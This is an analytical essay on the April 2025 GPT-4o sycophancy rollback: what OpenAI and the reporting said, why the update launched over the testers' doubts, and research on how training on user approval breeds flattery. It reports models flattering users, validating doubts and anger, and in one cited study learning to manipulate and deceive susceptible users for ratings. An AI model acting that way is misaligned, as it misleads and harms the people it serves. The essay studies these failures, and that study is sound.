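In its simpler April 29 post, OpenAI blames short-term feedback and says it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It mentions thumbs ratings only as a normal part of how it teaches models to apply its principles. Three days later, it said the update had introduced the thumbs signal. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Both of OpenAI's statements can be true if it had previously used the ratings in some other way, for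 instance to choose good example answers, and turned them into a reward only in April. OpenAI hasn't said whether this happened.

The posts also point to different lessons. If short-term feedback caused the problem, OpenAI measured users' satisfaction too early, and measuring it months later might have prevented the problem. If the cause was the mixture of signals, the same thumbs data might have done little harm alongside a stronger primary signal.

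News reports blurred this difference. The Decoder wrote on April 30 that OpenAI had given too much influence to "thumbs up" signals, which is a natural reading of the April 29 post but more specific than what the post said. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Will Depue, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, also blamed training on short-term feedback, and that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, acknowledged on Reddit that overweighting responses such as thumbs-ups had been a mistake.

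Georgetown Law presents Jang's best-known remark, "We didn't bake in enough nuance," as a comment on how OpenAI used feedback. VentureBeat puts it next to her account of earlier efforts to reduce false statements, which had made models hedge everything. At least one of them seems to have the context wrong, so the remark shouldn't count as an admission about thumbs ratings.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries' investigation for the New York Times, published in November 2025, gives the most direct account. They write that on the Monday of the rollback the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room, and that various teams examined what had gone into the withdrawn version, known internally as HH. The teams found that in training they had "weighted too heavily the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked." This account attributes the problem to that one cause rather than a combination of changes, and does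 not qualify it with "likely."

Some of the employees who spoke to the Times did so without the company's approval, so they had less reason to protect its version. But they were describing, months later, the same internal inquiry that OpenAI drew on, and the article leaves out which experiment identified the cause and whether anyone disagreed. The article therefore adds more evidence that staff believed users' approval had too much weight than that they were right.

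### Approval data before April

SiliconANGLE reported that Reddit users were already discussing ChatGPT's "praise bias" at the start of 2025 and saying that it was impossible to get critical feedback from it. A signal introduced in April can't explain those earlier complaints.

OpenAI had been using its users' preferences before the April 2025 update. In August 2024, it announced a GPT-4o update in its release notes without saying exactly how the answers differed. It reported mainly that, in its experiments and feedback, ChatGPT users "tend to prefer" the new version. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing partly on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a larger effort in which researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers, asked which they preferred, and trained updates to GPT-4o on the choices.

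Such a choice records much the same thing as a thumbs-up, and this may be the pressure that the primary signal had been holding in check. If so, OpenAI had long been training its model partly on approval, and in April it gave approval enough weight that the public noticed. No company document confirms this, but it would explain why the complaints began months before the thumbs signal was added.

### The version that came back

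In its posts, OpenAI says only that users went back to "an earlier version" of GPT-4o with more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the late-March version, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024.

OpenAI much more likely went back to GG, the March version, than to the November one. Its May 2 post calls the restored model "the previous GPT‑4o version," and its release notes list no GPT-4o update between March 27 and April 25. According to the Times, OpenAI stopped at March because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. Going back to November would also have lost the improvements OpenAI announced in January. The confusion may come from how OpenAI labels its models. Developers did not yet have a dated copy of the March version when it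 was released, so somebody looking for the last version with a date in its name could easily have ended up with an older one.

The rollback replaced a very flattering model with an earlier one that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thought too flattering. His complaint about ChatGPT's personality covered "the last couple of GPT-4o updates," those of March and April, though he also found "some very good parts" in the personality, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (2025) also attributes the change to a series of updates.

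The rollback was more like a king sending away his newest favorite and recalling the previous one than replacing a yes-man with an honest adviser.

### How the account fits the theory

Prediction 1 was that conformity increases as the evaluator's opinion gets more weight in the reward. OpenAI's account fits this. OpenAI gave users' approval more weight, or at least gave its primary signal less, and the model flattered more. When OpenAI restored the earlier version, the worst of the flattery stopped.

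That is weaker support than it sounds. The rollback removed the memory and data changes together with the thumbs signal, so the improvement afterward doesn't show which of them had caused the trouble. The April update also can't be used to test how fast conformity grows, for instance whether doubling the weight quadruples the pull, as in Rusinowska and Vergopoulos' model, because OpenAI hasn't said how much it changed the weight. The support may also be partly circular, because AI researchers had suspected for years that training on approval produces flattery, and a company looking for an explanation over a weekend would naturally think of that first. Studies in which researchers deliberately vary the reward are a much better test.

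OpenAI's evidence is mixed on Prediction 2, that conformity grows with the adviser's knowledge of what the evaluator thinks. Memory gives the model this kind of knowledge by carrying facts about a person from one conversation to the next. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that memory "broadly increases it."

People usually show what answer they hope for in the question itself, so under Prendergast's model, ChatGPT's memory should matter mostly when they don't. OpenAI's statement that memory worsened sycophancy in "some cases" is consistent with this, but also with memory having no consistent effect.

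The harms OpenAI listed support the prediction a little better. OpenAI says the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions." A model that praised everyone regardless would not do this. To fuel a user's anger, it has to recognize from the conversation that the user is angry and at whom, and take the user's side.

### What OpenAI has not published

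OpenAI's account leaves out specific information, mostly numbers that the company had at the time or could have produced.

- The weights of the reward signals before and after the update. These would show whether the thumbs signal was a large part of the reward or a small addition that tipped a close balance.
- The A/B figures. OpenAI hasn't given the number of users in the trial, its length or the size of their preference for the new version.
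- Ablations, which are versions of a model trained with one ingredient left out. Three extra versions, one without the thumbs signal, one without the memory changes and one without the fresher data, would show which change mattered most. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained any.
- Sycophancy scores for HH and GG on the same test. Without them, "more balanced" is only the company's description.
- The ratings from the weekend itself. If thumbs-downs rose sharply between Friday and Sunday, then users do mark flattery down once they notice it, which would count against prediction 4, that satisfaction hides the problem. If the ratings stayed high while people complained on social media, the prediction would look very strong.

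Outsiders had little time to fill these gaps. The Decoder noted on April 26 that one of OpenAI's access points for developers always led to the current ChatGPT model. Outsiders could therefore have tested HH directly, but OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

Georgetown Law's brief, published three months after the rollback, found that OpenAI had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The brief's open questions include who approved the launch, what the company already knew about sycophancy, and how the update scored on the company's own safety measures.

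State governments have since demanded some of this information. On June 12, 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If the company has to hand over test results and messages from before April 25, 2025, they will be better evidence than either post, because the people who wrote them didn't yet have a failure to explain.

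## The decision to launch over the testers' doubts

Until the subpoenaed records come out, most of the evidence about who knew what before the launch comes from OpenAI's May 2 post and the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times. In both accounts, testers had doubts, but the accounts differ on how clearly the testers expressed them.

### How HH won

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He wanted to know how people used the product, and in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track usage by the hour, day, week and month. Turley told the Times that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

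OpenAI had many candidates for the April update, and it A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety on some of its users. Users preferred the version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

The first round of this contest probably made flattery more important in the second. All the finalists had done well on intelligence and safety, so they probably differed less in those respects than in their manner. As an invented example, suppose users' liking for a model is its usefulness score plus its flattery score. If the finalists all score 8 or 9 for usefulness and 1 to 4 for flattery, a model with 8 and 4 beats one with 9 and 2. Flattery can therefore decide the contest even if users care much more about usefulness.

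HH then went through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team had spent years making a stiff chatbot friendlier, but one member told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." It could also have launched a runner-up from the A/B test, or kept the March version for another few weeks while someone looked into the complaint. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports whether anyone suggested either option.

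### Two versions of the warning

OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both could be true. The testers may have discussed sycophancy among themselves and then given the decision-makers a milder verdict. OpenAI's sentence could also mean that nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, even if some noticed it. Or the team may have opened the channel only after users began complaining. The Times describes the channel before it describes the launch, but gives no date.

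Some evidence supports OpenAI's version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, acknowledged an internal debate over how much personality is too much. People having that debate could well have complained about HH's tone without calling it sycophantic. But OpenAI admits in its post that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while." It is hard to believe that nobody on the team in charge of tone made the connection.

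Each side also has a reason to slant its account. OpenAI's decision is easier to excuse if the warning was vague, and employees may remember their warning as clearer than it was, now that everyone agrees they were right. Still, three people are less likely to misremember whether a Slack channel existed than how a conversation was worded, so the channel probably existed. It is unknown whether the people who approved the launch had read it.

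The accounts also seem to order the checks differently. OpenAI lists hands-on testing before the A/B test, while the Times describes the vibe check as a further hurdle after HH had won. If the testers spoke first, managers could have treated the A/B result as an answer to the testers' doubts. If they spoke last, they were objecting to a version that had already beaten its rivals.

Later retellings made the conflict sharper. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* that the team "warned against the release" and that management approved it to prioritize engagement metrics. The Times reported only that the team found HH off and that "performance metrics won out over vibes." The team could have told colleagues that the model felt wrong without asking them to stop the launch, and no one has shown the managers' motive. The Times didn't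 name the person who authorized the release.

### Advisers who did speak up

Applied inside OpenAI, yes-man theory predicts that staff will tell decision-makers what they want to hear. Staff knew what that was. A Wall Street Journal story, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes internal dashboards that showed how much GPT-4o added to ChatGPT's daily user count. Staff heard about these figures at town-hall meetings and on Slack.

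Some of them objected anyway, and more than once. Before the doubts about HH, staff had warned that overusing signals of user preference in training could make the model unsafe, according to people who worked on it. Engineers kept using those signals because GPT-4o did so well with users.

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Morrison and Milliken offer a theory of the opposite case, in which employees know about a problem and don't tell their superiors. They trace the silence to managers who fear negative feedback and believe that management knows best, that employees are self-interested and that dissent is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and build few channels for criticism from below. Employees come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless, so silence becomes normal.

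OpenAI doesn't fit this description well. It had a team whose job included criticizing the model's manner, and its process included a stage for such criticism, which testers used. No one has reported that a tester suffered for objecting. Many employees spoke to the Times anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, but a company can punish leaks to reporters and still tolerate criticism in a meeting.

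This evidence is incomplete because people who kept quiet leave no record. If OpenAI is right that the testers reported only that the model felt "slightly off," some of them may have softened a harsher opinion, which would be mild conformity. Silence didn't cause the decision to launch, but Morrison and Milliken's theory may apply better to what came afterward. Staff who had seen two warnings overridden because of usage figures had reason to think a third would be useless, and could have kept quiet as a result.

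### Where the good news came from

Nobody needed to falsify the A/B test's favorable results, which pleased people who wanted ChatGPT to grow. Staff credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*.

Turley defended this measure in a podcast that OpenAI (2025) published on July 1. He denied that the company optimized for time spent on ChatGPT and argued that long-term retention is a sign of value, since someone who comes back three months later must be getting something from it. The argument is reasonable, but the trial of HH could hardly have tested it. The March version was only about four weeks old when HH replaced it, so any comparison between the two was shorter than that, and over a few weeks people may return to a charming adviser as readily as to a useful one.

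Prediction 4 was that the evaluator's satisfaction hides the problem, so a flattering model would do well in an A/B test, as HH did. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in the podcast that only "a small fraction of our power users" had flagged the sycophancy and that most people hadn't noticed it. He was defending the company's response, and his claim makes the failure look smaller, but if he is right, a larger trial of the same kind would also have missed the problem.

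The prediction also fits what happened in March, when Altman and other executives received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Although the emails appeared to be praise, Altman forwarded them to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it, which a captured ruler would not do.

This support for prediction 4 has limits. Users in the trial were judging all of HH, including any improvements in science or memory, and may have preferred it despite the flattery. Their satisfaction also hid the problem only from them. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong by talking to the model, probably because they were there to judge its manner and didn't want its advice about their own lives. Flattery at a court is likewise often plain to everyone except the ruler.

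### A vague warning against hard numbers

A simpler explanation than the comparison with courtiers is that managers had good test scores and a successful trial, and they trusted those results over some colleagues who thought the model felt off.

OpenAI's managers had learned from the company's history to launch despite doubts. Chen recalled on the OpenAI podcast that the night before ChatGPT's original launch in 2022, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. OpenAI launched it anyway, to enormous success. Turley called the doubts of that time a humbling "reminder of how wrong we all are when it comes to AI." Both men also thought that a bad update does little harm if the company can quickly withdraw it. Managers who believe this will often launch despite their unease, whatever it is about.

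An invented calculation shows how the managers could have reasoned sensibly and still gone wrong. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw in its manner. Testers complain about 60 percent of the flawed updates, and also about 20 percent of the sound ones, because people dislike change. Managers believe that sound updates win their A/B tests 80 percent of the time and flawed ones 20 percent. Now an update wins its test, but testers have complained about it.

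- The chance that an update is flawed, draws complaints and wins is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012.
- The chance that it is sound, draws complaints and wins is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144.

The probability of a serious flaw is therefore 0.012 / 0.156, or about 8 percent, and launching looks reasonable. But if the flaw is flattery, users enjoy it, and flawed updates might win 90 percent of their A/B tests. The probability of a flaw then rises to 0.054 / 0.198, or about 27 percent. Without an A/B test it would have been 25 percent, so the win was, if anything, a slight reason to believe the testers.

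Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. He was right in this case, because OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" for sycophancy, so its managers shouldn't have treated the results as evidence against the testers' doubts. A/B tests can be a good reason to overrule testers on other complaints, such as that answers are too short, if users in the trial are happy with the length.

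The plainer reading explains the managers' behavior better than the picture of a vain king does, since they withdrew HH within days even though users in the trial had preferred it. Yes-man theory still helps explain why their evidence was wrong in HH's favor. An ordinary measurement error could just as easily have made HH look worse than it was, but a measure of approval tends to overrate a flatterer, and managers eager for growth have little reason to question it.

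### The missing test

A sycophancy test could have given the testers data to support their doubts. For example, OpenAI could have given HH and the March version the same hundred bad business plans and had graders count the endorsements without knowing which model wrote which answer. If the March version had endorsed 20 plans and HH 60, managers would have had data against the launch as well as for it.

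OpenAI could have started from Anthropic's 2022 evaluation, because Anthropic made a set of test questions public (Georgetown Law links to them). OpenAI's own Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, but no launch test checked whether a new model followed it.

OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' doubts partly because it had aimed its safety tests mostly at malicious users, whereas a flattered user is a victim with no bad intentions. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Its research on mirroring and emotional reliance hadn't yet become part of the launch process, and employees told the Times that work on sycophancy tests was already underway. The company also expected the update to be fairly subtle.

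Georgetown Law points to a wider cause. It cites a Financial Times report from two weeks before the launch that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. However, nobody has linked that cut to the missing sycophancy test, and OpenAI's post suggests that its launch process had never included such a test.

Borrowing Anthropic's test might not have been enough. Its 2022 questions typically describe a user and his opinions, and the test measures whether the model's answers on politics or philosophy shift to match. A model could do acceptably on these and still praise the idea of a soggy cereal cafe. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler blames OpenAI for not running the right tests, but also asks what they would have shown.

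A test also needs a passing score. The March version was itself too flattering, so requiring a new model to be about as good as the current one would have set a low standard. If that requirement allowed a small margin for error, each update could be slightly more flattering than the last and still pass.

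## Studies of training on user approval

Outsiders can't rerun the April 2025 update, but researchers have studied the kind of training behind it on other models. They have examined which answers people choose, trained models on ratings, and worked out mathematically when such training makes a model more agreeable. Training on approval produced flattery in some of these studies, though less reliably than the comparison with courtiers suggests.

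### Evidence from before the update

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for feedback on an argument, a poem or a solution to a math problem, sometimes adding that they liked the text, disliked it or had written it. The chatbots gave the same text warmer feedback when the user claimed to like it and colder feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. They also gave in easily when challenged. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

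The companies had trained all five chatbots partly on human preferences, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in such preferences. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had published, in which people had picked the more helpful of two answers, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being picked if the others stayed the same. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. But no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked.

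Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Anthropic used a program to score answers during the training of Claude 2. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often as the number of candidates grew. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same program, the model came to repeat users' mistakes and give biased feedback more often. Some sycophancy was already there when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

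In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on feedback from simulated users, a signal closer to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive those users for better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately. Extra safety training and automated filters helped in some settings and backfired in others.

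This finding complicates prediction 7, that flattery goes to those with the power to reward it. Even with pooled ratings, a model that can tell from a conversation who will reward flattery may flatter only those people, and a company that tests it on ordinary users would miss the problem. The susceptible users in this experiment were programs built to reward manipulation, so the experiment shows what the incentive can produce but doesn't measure how often real users create it.

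### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training on people's preferences affects flattery differently depending on which answers earn high rewards. This would help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results. The usual method for such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

They consider a user who reveals a false belief, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of well-rewarded answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the optimization strength, or how hard training pushes toward high rewards.

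The change in how often the model agrees follows exactly:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

A is 1 for an answer that agrees with a false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. E is an average over the original model's answers, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to get larger multipliers than correcting ones. The denominator is always positive, so the direction of the change depends only on the sign of the covariance. Training therefore increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones.

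The formula can also be written with p, the share of the original model's answers that agree:

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / E[e^(βr)]

The average multiplier is m₁ for agreeing answers and m₀ for correcting ones. If the original model almost always corrects the user, p is close to zero and training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. This gives a version of prediction 3, that flattery is worst where the evaluator cannot check the answer. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, flattery depends on the manager's ignorance of the truth, but in this formula it also depends on the adviser's own uncertainty, because training shifts a chatbot less toward agreement if it already gives the right answer nearly every time. Arithmetic should therefore be safer than business advice, since users can check it more easily and the chatbot is more often right.

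When optimization is weak, training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap, and they warn that it can mislead when optimization is strong. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5, so corrections average 0.5. If the original model agrees half the time, training at a strength of 0.1 raises agreement to 51 percent. At a strength of 1, training favors the rare high-scoring corrections so heavily that agreement falls to 15 percent. Conversely, rare flattering answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

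Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, a narrower definition than most complaints about the April update used. But their formula works for any measurable behavior in an answer, so A could instead record whether the answer praises the user.

### Diluting the main signal

OpenAI believes that its April changes weakened the primary reward signal, and the formula shows what that could do. Suppose a model can give a frank answer or a flattering one, and at first gives each half the time. The main signal scores the frank answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal scores them 0 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer's advantage in reward is:

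0.6 × (1 − w) + 1.0 × w − 1.0 × (1 − w) = 1.4w − 0.4

The advantage is positive when w is above 0.29. The table shows how often the model flatters after training at an optimization strength of 5. For comparison, the last column shows how often it flatters when a signal that scores both answers 0.5, such as a score for good grammar, replaces the thumbs signal.

| Weight of the new signal | Flattery's advantage with thumbs | Flattering answers with thumbs | Flattering answers with grammar |
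|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.1 | −0.26 | 21% | 14% |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | 35% | 17% |
| 0.3 | +0.02 | 52% | 20% |
| 0.4 | +0.16 | 69% | 23% |

At a weight of 0.1, training still cuts flattery from 50 percent to 21. But users compare a new version with the previous one, not with the untrained model. If the previous version had learned from the main signal alone, they would see flattery rise from 12 percent to 21.

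Both signals increase flattery, but only the thumbs signal can make it more common than it was before training, because that signal rewards flattery directly. The numbers in this example are invented, but if the real update resembled it, users' liking for agreeable answers caused most of the increase in flattery. OpenAI says only that this preference likely amplified the problem.

Prediction 1, that conformity grows with the weight of the evaluator's opinion, holds throughout the table, but the growth has a different shape from the one in Rusinowska and Vergopoulos' model. Here the advantage rises in a straight line, while the share of flattering answers climbs fastest around the point where the advantage changes sign. A company that raised the weight in small steps could see modest changes at first and then a large one. The prediction also depends on the evaluator rewarding conformity, which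 the theories of yes-men assume. If users gave higher ratings to frank answers, more weight on their opinion would reduce flattery.

### Tests on public reward models

To find out how often rewards favor agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one question, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says he thinks so but isn't sure. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences.

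All three reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on a similar share of the questions, roughly 30 to 40 percent, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Shapira and colleagues then drew several answers from a different model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favored it and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

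The reward favored correction on most questions, so training would usually have helped. The figure of 30 to 40 percent may also be too high or too low, because the instructions changed the style of the answers as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues admit that a reward model may have been scoring an encouraging tone. The test of direction has limited value because the same reward model sorted the questions and picked the winning answers. It mainly confirms that the mathematics holds for real models, which learn from limited data and never reach the ideal case.

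Picking the highest scorer from several candidates requires no training, yet it increases any trait that is more common among high scorers. OpenAI did something similar with whole models when it chose the version called HH, so approval could have influenced the April update through both the training reward and the choice among finished versions.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

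penalty = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

In the diluted-signal example, a thumbs weight of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.16, which equals the flattering answer's advantage. The two answers then tie, and the model flatters half the time, as it did before training. With a thumbs weight of 0.1, the penalty is zero because training already reduces flattery. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet their condition, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of learning from feedback.

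They derived this penalty but didn't test it. They point to earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. In practice, the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including implicit agreement, and to know that the user is wrong. It also only restores the original model's behavior. In the example, it leaves flattery at 50 percent, while the main signal alone had reduced it to 12 percent.

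### A thumbs-up model at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two responses. Meta also trained small models on its users' behavior, including one that predicts whether a user will react to a message with a thumbs-up.

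The predicted thumbs-ups largely matched the annotators' judgments of which version of the chatbot was better, but they also depended on things other than the quality of the response. Users often didn't rate a clarifying question but did rate the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up model favored long answers over useful questions. Its predictions also reflected how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation. And because users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, the model favored flattering endings. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

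Their examples of flattery are "thank you" and "have a good night." These are good manners rather than sycophancy in the usual sense, since nothing in a farewell calls for correction. The mistake is more like that of a restaurant that notices diners leave tips at the end of the meal and credits the mints that come with the bill. A thumbs signal can reward the wrong thing without appealing to anyone's vanity.

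Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user behavior were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They kept the thumbs-up model as an extra score for selecting example responses to train the chatbot on.

A failed update also influenced Meta's decision. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 of the chatbot above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually high rate. But in a week-long A/B test, the breadth of engagement barely changed and its depth fell by 2.9 percent. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning that the chatbot is exploiting errors in the reward model.

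The similarity to ChatGPT is limited, because Meta's characters exist to entertain people, and Meta's version 12 did badly with users while OpenAI's HH did well. Meta's A/B test caught a chatbot that had learned to score well with a program, but a chatbot that has learned to please users would pass the same test.

### How much people favor agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a different group, mostly at Meta, argues against blaming human ratings for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often counted all agreement as sycophancy, even when the user was right. They built an automated grader that first judges whether a user's claim is valid and then rates the answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its ratings of whether an answer was inappropriately agreeable matched human judgments about 92 percent of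 the time.

They applied it to three sets of human preferences. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used. Chatbot Arena collects public votes comparing answers from different models, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

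| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps were small, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement also appears where the user is right. This changes how to read Sharma and colleagues' 2023 finding that people favored answers matching the user's beliefs, because they didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong.

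A small gap can still matter, because training magnifies it. If people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 54 percent of the time, which is about Chatbot Arena's overall gap if ties are split evenly, a reward model will usually score the flattering answer higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(54/46), or 0.16. With that advantage, in the last row of the diluted-signal table, flattery rose from 50 percent of answers to 69 percent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the datasets but didn't train a model on them, so they can't rule this out. Shapira and colleagues add that a count of wins can even point in the wrong direction, because agreeing answers can win more often and still earn a lower average reward if people nearly always reject a few of them.

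The gaps give some support to prediction 3. In all three datasets, people favored agreement more on contested moral or interpersonal claims than on contested factual ones, which are easier to check. The largest gap in the table, 23.4 points, is for Chatbot Arena users who made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. But Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 266 common misconceptions on raters without internet access. The raters usually preferred a well-explained correction to a persuasive falsehood, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. People who can't check an answer are therefore more easily swayed by agreement, though not in every group.

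### Paid raters and people using the product

None of these datasets consists of thumbs ratings from ChatGPT. Most of the published evidence comes from people assigned to compare answers, who probably rate them differently from people using a product.

The person who rates an answer in ChatGPT is usually the person who asked the question. If they believe something false, an answer that agrees with them will look correct as well as pleasant. A paid rater who doesn't share the belief has no such reason to favor that answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces the most sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. In Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions, the raters didn't hold the false beliefs themselves but were still sometimes fooled.

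Paid raters also see two answers side by side, and a frank answer can make a gushing one look silly. ChatGPT users normally see only one answer and choose whether to rate it. Meta's experience suggests they often do so when a conversation has gone well and is ending. Paid raters have instructions and must judge every example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise think Community Alignment's annotators may have judged answers with values more explicitly in mind, while Chatbot Arena's voters simply picked what they liked.

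Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like a thumbs button because its voters are real users. They favored agreement by 16.3 points when the stakes were high and by 7.8 when they were low. The paid raters of HH-RLHF, who imagined that they had written the requests, favored it by only 2.9 points when the stakes were high and by 12.5 when they were low. People may want reassurance most about their own serious problems but recommend caution about other people's. This explanation is uncertain because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers. If it is right, studies of paid raters underestimate how much a thumbs signal rewards flattery, especially in cases like that of the user who said he was stopping his medication.

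### Flattery without thumbs

The pressure to agree can come not only from human raters but also from language models that companies use as judges to score answers against written criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write rubrics for attractive qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, with no mention of sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony nevertheless rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

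They then trained a small Llama model on 20 such qualities, once with a rubric that rewarded the quality and once with a rubric that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the rewarding rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, against 36.9 percent for the others. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to about 3 points, as the theory of Shapira and colleagues predicts. This supports prediction 1 only indirectly, because the researchers varied the length of training, not the weight of anyone's approval. They had also chosen the 20 qualities as likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 random qualities, the rubrics sometimes made the model more sycophantic and sometimes less.

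Replacing thumbs ratings with an automated judge wouldn't necessarily have prevented the problem. An automated judge doesn't feel flattered, but it can still reward flattery if the people who write its rubric confuse good behavior with agreement.

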